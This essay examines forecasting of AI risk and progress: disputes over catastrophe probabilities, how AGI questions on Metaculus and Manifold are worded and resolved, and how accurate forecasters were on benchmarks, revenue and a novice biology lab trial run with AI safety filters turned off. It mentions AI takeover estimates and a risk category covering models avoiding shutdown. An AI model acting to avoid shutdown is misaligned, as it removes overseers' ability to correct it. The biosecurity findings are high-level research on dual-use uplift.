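One of the best objections to Narayanan and Kapoor came from a reader, who pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that restricting AI is unnecessary. Yet they say that it is, and even that restrictions would probably make extinction more likely. They had already explained this difference in a footnote, arguing that whoever wants to limit people's freedom has to justify the estimate behind the limit. Not everyone will apply that political principle as they do. Someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a danger on the rest of the world will want the companies to prove that the danger is small. Better forecasting would not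 resolve that disagreement about who has to justify their estimate.

A product manager at Metaculus answered them in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, pointing out that "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one. The manager imagines one person who puts AI risk at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and, if it happened, would raise their estimate of AI risk to one in a thousand. The second gives it an 80% chance and would barely change their estimate. Comparing their reactions helps them see where they differ.

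The example contains a mistake. A 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times what the first person claimed to believe. Nobody could have found that mistake if the two had only said "negligible" and "serious", so it helps the manager's case. But numbers can be consistent with each other and still all be wrong, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

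The manager also cites Metaculus's forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Newspapers and politicians were making contradictory claims at the time, and the forecast gave readers a single figure to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this, because news about the invasion arrived every week and the answer came within three months.

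Another reader raised a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor had missed. A probability of AI catastrophe includes a guess about what people will do to prevent one. A forecaster may say 1% because they expect strict laws, and a politician may then decide from that 1% that strict laws are unnecessary. Scientists can first estimate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody tried to deflect it, but AI risk has no such starting point, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product people will buy.

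FRI's remedy is the conditional forecast, such as an estimate of how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Rosenberg says decision-makers often find these forecasts the most helpful. They still depend on judgment, but they cover narrower, nearer-term questions, and a politician can use them to see what might change if a law passed.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts much of the diagnosis but wants more numbers instead of fewer. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes randomness from ignorance. If a die has one side marked with a star, two blank sides and three hidden sides, the roll is random, but most of the difficulty comes from not knowing what is on the hidden sides. Lohn would have experts divide their certainty into three parts that add up to one: evidence for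 the event, evidence against it, and ignorance. He calls the first part Belief. Plausibility is one minus the evidence against.

| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Implied probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling a star | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| Catastrophe, expert who claims full knowledge | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Catastrophe, expert who admits near-total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

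The implied probability is the evidence for an event divided by all the evidence for and against it. Two experts could both answer "25%" in an ordinary survey even if one has a firm view and the other thinks hardly anything is known. Lohn thinks this kind of confusion may cause some of the huge disagreements about AI risk.

His method lets experts express ignorance more honestly, but it makes them somewhat less accountable. A venue can score a forecast of 25% once the outcome is known, but no outcome can show that an expert was wrong to claim 99.6% ignorance. The method also gives a minister little help in deciding whether to regulate if it assigns catastrophe a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%.

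### False reassurance

People who fear AI have a different complaint about XPT, which is that superforecasters' reputation as the best judges available gives weight to their low estimates. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was 0.38%, far below the AI experts'. After the results appeared, one contributor to an effective altruist forum argued that everyone should revise their views on AI risk because Tetlock had shown that superforecasters predict better than specialists. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who trust neither group's figure, would give the superforecasters' more weight.

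People alarmed about AI risk think that deferring to superforecasters lets amateurs judge the subject. Superforecasters earned their reputation on other subjects. On AI, both they and the specialists underestimated progress on three benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A former Metaculus employee wrote that professional forecasters, when asked about AI, often knew almost none of the arguments that it could be dangerous and had no interest in them. If that is typical, their low estimates reflect a habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, and readers are wrong to treat them as considered judgments.

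The sharpest version of this charge came in a comment on Rosenberg's defence. The commenter argued that if FRI advises AI companies on their scaling policies, and superforecasters think extinction very unlikely, then FRI has plausibly made those policies worse. The commenter admitted that it was hard to say without details, and quoted the superforecasters' estimate as 1%. That was their figure for extinction from any cause. Their figure for AI was lower still, which makes the worry greater. Rosenberg replied that the work had mostly concerned AI's usefulness to biological and cyber attackers, and the safeguards against it. On those subjects superforecasters and experts have broadly agreed. This is a good answer about the companies, but it doesn't address the people who quote the extinction figure in public.

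A better answer to them is that 0.38% should not reassure anyone, because across eight billion people it comes to about 30 million expected deaths. Forecasters could explain this whenever they publish, but they might not succeed. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite her remark as evidence that most people sort probabilities into "big" and "small" and forget the rest.

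Forecasters also disagree with one another, so there is no single verdict to quote. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, XPT's designers had hoped for one shared estimate but did not get it in most categories of risk. In 2022 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. A takeover need not mean extinction, so this figure isn't directly comparable with XPT's extinction estimates, but a politician who says that "the forecasters" aren't worried is still choosing some forecasters over others.

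These critics reasonably fear that a low forecast could lead officials or companies to drop precautions, but none of them names an official or company that has done so.

### Idle or influential

Marcus's objection is hard to reconcile with the fear of complacency. If no company has ever changed its policies because of FRI, then FRI has not weakened anyone's policies. Marcus can avoid the contradiction, because he only denied that forecasts had produced demonstrably *better* decisions, and he may think some have produced worse ones. When the Swift Centre commenter mentioned advising AI companies, Marcus's first reaction was that this was probably harmful. But if he thinks forecasting does harm, he can no longer object that it is a harmless game.

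Narayanan and Kapoor think probability estimates of AI risk contain almost no information, and that people mostly use them to signal that some experts are worried. Yet they wrote against the estimates because a government might act on them. They fear that inflated numbers will frighten politicians into stopping useful work, while people alarmed by AI fear that low numbers will make politicians complacent. The superforecasters' 0.38% worries both groups, since Narayanan and Kapoor think even that may be a vast overestimate.

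No event so far can show which camp is right about the number. The number's effect on decisions is easier to investigate, because someone could ask the officials and companies that received FRI's advice what they did differently. If Rosenberg could publish his confidential cases, and they showed that the forecasts had changed important decisions, they would undermine Marcus's complaint. They would also let the people who fear complacency check whether the changes had made anyone less safe.

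## Can claims about AI risk be written as questions that resolve?

An event can settle an argument about AI only if someone has first written a question that the event could resolve. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, ended its 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this is the only one of the report's nine predictions without a definition. Benaich grades the predictions a year later, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, but it is hard to see how he could grade "AGI 2027".

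In 2026, LEAP's panel forecast when AGI would arrive, using a more careful definition. The AI had to outdo the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date was 2050, which is 23 years after Benaich's date. Some of the gap may come from the definition rather than from disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

However, each condition that makes a question easier to settle can also move it further from what people were arguing about. The question may then resolve "yes" although what they feared hasn't happened, or "no" although it has. It may also stay open for years because nobody is responsible for checking. All of these problems affect two Metaculus questions about general AI, each with nearly 2,000 forecasters.

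### Metaculus's two questions

The easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), by a user called Anthony. It asks when a single AI system will be able to do four things that a typical college graduate would find easy:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest. Judges exchange messages with people and machines and try to tell which is which.
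- Solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the machine has to work out what "it" is.
- Match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. The system may have trained on fewer than ten SAT papers.
- Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

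It is hard to say how many of these tests AI has passed. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thought only the game was left of the four. The headline said that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was nearing the milestone. But Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, and the question requires one system to pass all four tests. He also could not easily have checked the limit on SAT papers in the training data, because AI companies seldom disclose what they train on.

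People also disagree about which test is hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picked the Turing test because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. Metaculus's administrators have said they expect reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. Such a judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon, and a commercial chatbot would reveal itself by refusing. A company's safety training could therefore stop a very capable system from passing.

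The question could also resolve "yes" too easily. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would* describes a hypothetical case in which someone trains an existing model further on exam questions, Winograd schemas and the game. The result would count as one system because the same network would do all the tasks, but it would be no more general or dangerous than before. A defender of the question replied that the tests are so varied that anything passing them all could do much else. That is plausible for a system that nobody had trained for the tests, but the question rules out only a bundle of specialised programs, so it would allow a single retrained network.

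Metaculus's harder question replaces all four tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy, gives the full criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges told to identify the machine. It must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must answer a large set of exam questions from many fields, scoring at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. It must also solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems on the first attempt.

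The question can resolve in three ways, and the first to occur counts. Someone may demonstrate a system that meets every condition. The developers may make a "confident credible statement" that their system could meet them. Or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author may decide by majority vote. Metaculus's administrators judge whether a Turing test was well designed. Counting developers' statements gives AI companies some control over the answer. A company could declare success for the prestige, or might keep quiet for fear of regulation.

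People might not learn what they want to know even from a fair ruling. The tasks on the list are all fairly short, so a system could pass and still be unable to run a project for months, while a system that could do every office job would fail if it couldn't build the car. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%, though with only seven traders. It will resolve based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, which is the kind of personal judgment that Metaculus's criteria were meant to replace.

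### What happened to the medians

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | not available |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

In the year to October 2026, the median forecast date for the harder question moved more than two and a half years earlier. The median for the easier question moved six weeks earlier, after moving eight months later in the summer of 2025. By October 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem, but a question involving school mathematics and an Atari game had still not resolved.

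A likely explanation is that the easier question now depends less on what AI can do than on whether anyone will run the tests. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on a demanding Turing test, someone asked when the tests would take place. A trader replied that there probably weren't any planned, and that building an AI to deceive the judges wouldn't be smart or easy. Metaculus' forecasters may have had similar doubts. In October 2026, they placed a quarter of their probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Either many of them thought that a qualifying system already existed but nobody had shown that it qualified, or they hadn't updated their forecasts.

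People tend to leave out the detail when they repeat the dates. Metaculus calls the subject of its first question "weakly general AI", but in one of its follow-up questions it asks how long after "(weak) AGI" the first superintelligent AI will arrive. November 2030 is the median date for passing a Turing test, an exam and a programming test and for building a model car, but the word AGI makes it easy to misread as the date when machines will equal people.

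If the titles are taken literally, the forecasts put superintelligence before general AI, which makes no sense. Forecasters expect superintelligence 28 months after "(weak) AGI". Counting from September 2027, that is January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians from different groups of forecasters don't add up neatly, so this doesn't prove that anyone is being inconsistent.

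Questions about risk can also depend on how AGI is defined. Metaculus asks whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and 168 forecasters give this a 1% chance. If the five years begin when a chatbot finishes an Atari game, the forecast covers a very different period from the one that concerns people who fear machines able to do every job.

### Four definitions, one group of forecasters

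XPT's superforecasters answered several versions of the question, and their median answers show how much the definition matters. The table gives those medians as reported in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post Hadshar wrote with FRI.

| What has to happen | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|
| One system passes a mixture of the tests in Metaculus's two questions | 50% chance by 2060 |
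| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much | 13% by 2070 |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year ("transformative AI") | 3.8% by 2070 |

The first two rows come from the 2022 tournament, in which about 30 superforecasters answered each question. The other two come from a survey of 78 superforecasters soon afterwards, which offered no reward for accuracy. Even allowing for that, the differences are very large. A journalist could accurately report either that superforecasters expected advanced AI by 2060 or that they thought AGI unlikely by 2070.

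Forecasters didn't always stick to the definitions either. In a survey, 58 of the tournament's experts gave a median 16% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year of world economic growth above 15%. Their median fell to 10% when the question used the same growth threshold without the label and extended the deadline to 2100. Anything that has happened by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second probability should have been at least as high as the first. The experts were probably responding partly to the phrase "transformative AI". Metaculus's forecasters may likewise be answering about AGI as they imagine it rather than as the question defines it.

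The format of the answer can matter even more than the label. In a survey that FRI published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When people answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Better resolution criteria would not have closed this gap, because the event was the same in both formats.

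### Letting people decide

If no list of tests captures AGI, a question writer can name a judge instead. XPT chose Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to start the debate about AI risk, and asked forecasters how likely he was to affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The question is easy to check, because he either says so or he doesn't. He can also consider kinds of evidence that nobody thought of in 2022. But forecasters have to predict his standards and his willingness to speak up, as well as AI progress. The five AI experts who answered put the chance at 46%, more than twice the superforecasters' figure. Nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from different expectations about AI rather than about Bostrom.

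LEAP asked its panellists to predict how the panel itself would vote on whether a slow, moderate or rapid scenario best matched AI progress by 2030. FRI asked about a vote because votes can be counted, even though people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true. This question produced the 23% figure that FRI first misreported as the chance of rapid AI progress.

The trouble is that the answers combine a prediction about AI with a prediction about the panel. Suppose a panellist thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% to do so if it doesn't. FRI scored these answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average vote she expects:

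0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

If FRI had scored the absolute error instead, her best answer would have been 20%. Neither figure is what she believes. An answer can also differ from the forecaster's belief in the other direction. Someone who had the same expectations about the panel and answered 23% would have to think that rapid progress had less than a 5% chance.

FRI could correct its report, but not the answers it had already collected. One superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question by mistake, and others probably did the same. FRI replied that its main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. It also defended asking about the panel, since if a stubborn panellist will call any amount of progress "rapid", it is more useful to ask what everyone else will say. A critic suggested asking both questions, one to learn what people believe and the other to score their forecasts,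 which seems the best solution.

People also interpreted the scenarios differently. In the slowest one offered, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could unload dishwashers in some homes. One critic put the chance of even this much progress by 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000, while some respondents thought it had already happened. If panellists can't agree about the present, the result of a vote in 2030 may depend more on how they read the descriptions than on what AI can do.

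Some Manifold users prefer to leave the criteria loose. Traders on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* argued over whether AGI meant passing a long Turing test against experts or being able to do the work of a remote employee. A related market had draft criteria that might change to fit "the spirit of the question". Loose criteria keep a question close to what people care about, but traders have to bet on how somebody will later interpret it.

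### Events that don't fit the wording

Even careful criteria can fail when something unexpected happens. In December 2025, *Time* magazine named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. Lockwood's (2026) *The limits of prediction markets* reports that bettors had staked $55 million on the choice at Polymarket and $19 million at Kalshi. More than $6 million of Polymarket's total was on "AI", according to 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year*. Both platforms ruled that "AI" had lost, because *Time* had honoured the people who make it. Kalshi paid those who had bet on Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, but Polymarket didn't.

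Manifold's *Who will be TIME Magazine's 2025 Person of the Year?* resolved in a third way. The user who settled it consulted other users, then gave 12% each to Huang and three others and the rest to "Other". A forecaster who had given Huang a 30% chance would have earned a Brier score of 0.49 under Kalshi's ruling and 0.09 under Polymarket's, a difference due entirely to how the two platforms resolved the question.

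Lockwood writes that Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among holders of a digital token, and that Kalshi had no formal procedure for them. She argues that most such bets concern "social facts", which people create and can interpret in different ways. Financial markets have the same difficulty. After Greece changed the terms of its government bonds in 2012, investors who held insurance against a default claimed that the change counted as one, and an industry committee had to decide. Such rulings can be contentious even when nobody cheats. Alexander makes a harsher complaint, that prediction markets and Metaculus constantly catch people out by gaming the resolution criteria, though he gives no example.

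A question about company policy can become impossible to resolve if the company changes the policy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. In April, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risk categories, and the organisers had to declare the question void. Forecasters received no score on it, regardless of how much more persuasive the models became that year.

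Questions based on OpenAI's own risk ratings required forecasters to predict the company's candour as well as the danger. Using those ratings had seemed sensible because OpenAI had the staff and access to test its models. But some forecasters expected the company to avoid reporting higher risks, which would bring more scrutiny. Three questions on its other categories did resolve, all "yes", so the method can work while the company keeps its ratings in place.

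In its ninth wave, LEAP avoided company ratings by asking when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered a halt to all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

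The ruling was correct. Some panellists had predicted late dates because they thought that governments usually regulate how people use a product after release, and marking them wrong would have been unfair. But people who wanted to know whether a government would cut off access to a powerful model got their answer that June, while the LEAP question stayed open. A broader question would have covered the order, but also many lesser restrictions that hardly anyone would call a turning point.

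### Which claims survive

Claims about AI risk are easiest to write as questions that resolve when they concern harms that somebody already counts. LEAP asked about losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The FBI will publish a figure for 2031 that can resolve the question, but the total includes frauds in which AI plays no part. FRI tried to isolate AI's contribution by asking for two forecasts. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. Only one of those conditions can come true, and someone must decide which one did before the right forecast can be scored, which brings back the disagreement about the scenarios.

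Larger disasters are easy to notice but harder to attribute to AI. The same wave included a question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, and most forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. If a hospital network failed after an engineer approved a faulty update written by an AI, some people would blame the AI and others the engineer. When panellists considered catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, some argued that they could hardly imagine one without AI, because AI was becoming entangled with every possible cause. Others thought the main non-AI dangers remained separate. The two groups could therefore resolve a question about the same catastrophe differently.

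Forecasting questions may leave out a more important kind of claim altogether. Many people who worry about AI fear that humans will permanently lose control of their future, even if most of them survive. XPT's questions covered extinction and mass death instead. An FRI staff member who was not there when the team chose the questions guessed that these were easier to define. Deaths are easier to check than a loss of control, which might happen gradually, with elections and governments still in place. XPT's low extinction figures are therefore not a reply to people whose main fear is a takeover.

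Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them specialists, to build conditional trees. A tree starts from a distant outcome, such as an AI catastrophe, and branches into earlier events that would make it more or less likely. Forecasts of those earlier events can be scored within a few years, unlike forecasts of the distant outcome. How much each event should change anyone's estimate of the catastrophe is still a matter of opinion.

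Claims about whether a policy would make AI safer are even harder to write as questions that resolve. Alexander notes that a market can pay out only on observable events, and nobody observes what would have happened under a different policy. Asking for the chance of catastrophe if a strict AI law passes doesn't isolate the law's effect. Governments may pass such laws only after a frightening accident, so the forecast could be higher with the law than without it even if the law helps. FRI is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same saved position with a single change, to study how well AI forecasters can separate a decision's effect from the circumstances that lead to it.

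## How accurate forecasters have been about AI

Enough forecasts about AI have passed their deadlines to check them against what happened. Most were about how well AI systems would score on tests, since those questions are the easiest to write and settle. Fewer were about what AI would do outside tests, such as how much money it would earn or whether it would help a beginner make a virus.

### Skills and test scores

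By mid-2025, 38 of XPT's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects from nuclear weapons to carbon capture. The AI results surprised the participants most. Besides the Olympiad gold medal, they included high scores on the benchmarks MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had given to what AI systems later achieved.

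| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The table appears to show the chance forecasters gave to AI scoring at least as well as it did on each benchmark. If so, the best forecasts would be near 50%, not 100%. For example, a forecaster who expects a score of 70%, and thinks higher and lower scores equally likely, gives a 50% chance to a score of 70% or more. If AI then scores exactly 70%, the forecast could hardly have been better. By that standard, the experts were nearly right about QuALITY, and the superforecasters were much too low on all three benchmarks.

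These four misses are also weaker evidence than four unrelated ones would be. The participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Most of them failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve, and that one mistake would have made all four forecasts wrong.

The experts' greater accuracy on AI doesn't prove that they understood their subject better. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and were less accurate there. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, against forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Perhaps specialists tend to expect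 their own field to move quickly, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate.

Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a gap that chance could easily produce. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

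Forecasters predicted benchmark scores more accurately when they looked only one year ahead. The 421 people who took the AI Digest's survey, most of whom worked or studied in AI and expected rapid progress, forecast the best scores AI would reach by the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual scores.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
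|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

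Respondents who explained their low forecasts on Cybench often hadn't extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny. The median forecast was clearly too high on only one benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified. Some respondents correctly argued that companies were tuning their models for that test, but scores still didn't reach 90%.

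Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, so the respondents as a group judged their own uncertainty well.

LEAP's experts were much less accurate about a coding test, even though they too were forecasting only a year ahead. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast the best score AI would get on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

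The experts' error sounds worse than it was, because the set contained only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added two problems to what some AI system could already do. The 2026 forecast of 14% amounted to about two correct answers, so the experts were off by three problems, and on a benchmark this small a difference of that size can make progress look sudden.

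### Money, opinion and official ratings

The AI Digest's respondents were less accurate about what would happen outside the tests. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is roughly what a company would earn in a year if it kept selling at its latest rate.

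The respondents' revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The survey's total was $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's share dated from August 2024, and by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. It grew 4.8 times, so even tripling the correct starting figure, to $19.2 billion, would have been too low. The respondents were also overconfident, since only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the result.

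Forecasters made the opposite mistake about public opinion, overestimating how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share had been about 0.4%. The median respondent expected it to reach 2% by the end of 2025, but it was about 0.6%. Some respondents who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and safety worries to draw much more attention to AI.

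The results on OpenAI's own risk ratings were mixed. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do so for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as avoiding being shut down. It raised both. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would go from medium to high, and it did. Their Brier score for that question was 0.49, compared with 0.16 and 0.12 for the other two.

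Benchmark scores are easier to forecast than revenue or public concern. AI companies publish new scores every few months, so forecasters can extend a trend. The scale usually has a ceiling and seldom changes, and companies often work to raise their scores. Revenue also depends on prices, customers and rivals. The share of Americans who name technology as the main problem depends on what else worries them, so a recession could lower that share without making anyone less afraid of AI. Epoch AI thinks respondents did worse on such questions partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer, and suggests collecting more.

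Benchmarks are easy to forecast, which limits what an accurate forecast of them can show. RE-Bench's tasks are well defined and give quick feedback, whereas AI researchers work with huge bodies of code and many tasks at once. A person could predict AI's RE-Bench scores exactly and still not know when AI will be able to do a researcher's job.

### From the test to the laboratory

Biology is the best field for comparing forecasts of a test score with forecasts of its practical effect. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the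 Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems with laboratory experiments.

Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, before the study came out. The institute thought AI had probably also reached a second of the thirteen capabilities it asked about, which was giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

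Nobody can yet score the 1.5%, but researchers have tested whether AI makes a beginner competent in a laboratory, which is one step on the way from a test score to an epidemic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters turned off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

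The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists had forecast both figures before the results were known.

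| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard that work is to learn. The superforecasters were the most accurate, but the groups were so small that the differences between them are not statistically significant.

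Forecasters were clearly wrong about how many beginners with AI would succeed. The 27% success rate they forecast would have meant 21 people, but only four succeeded. It is less clear that they were wrong about how much AI helps. Their overall median forecast for beginners with AI was about 2.25 times their median for beginners without it. Hong and colleagues combined evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on the core sequence by 1.32, with plausible values from 0.69 to 2.35. The whole trial had only nine successes, which is too few to rule out the forecast.

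Other results from the trial suggest that AI did help a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and people with AI generally got further through the procedures. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The benefit is much larger on biology problems that people solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

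The trial may also understate how much AI could help a determined person. In a post for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors notes that many participants may have been slow to learn to use AI well. For example, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, which might have helped them work out why an experiment had failed. Four new leading models also came out during the trial.

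Even so, the forecasters seem to have erred in both directions. They expected AI to take years to match virologists on a written test, which it did within months, and they overestimated how much AI would help beginners with lab work. The trial also makes it harder to judge the AI Digest's respondents, who scored badly for doubting that OpenAI would raise its weapons rating. Many of them had doubted that AI could meaningfully help non-experts make such weapons. OpenAI's rating counted against that opinion, while the trial gave it some support, but only for models older than the company's latest by the end of the year.

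### The Millennium Prize forecast

LEAP's panel also forecast an achievement far harder than a benchmark, giving AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. For earlier dates, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts among 277 experts of 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. The experts answered in August and September 2025, about a year before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution.

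The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone in the history of mathematics and notes that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. LEAP's question allows for such cooperation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a panel of five mathematicians specialising in the field judges whether AI's help was substantial. If the panel agrees it was, the 60% forecast for 2040 gets a Brier score of 0.16.

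The score for the earlier dates depends on whether a problem counts as solved before the prize is awarded. Many panellists gave low probabilities because the prize's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. If a solution is enough, the 10% forecast for 2027 scores 0.81, which is very bad. If the prize must be awarded first, the question can't resolve "yes" by 2027, and the same forecast scores 0.01.

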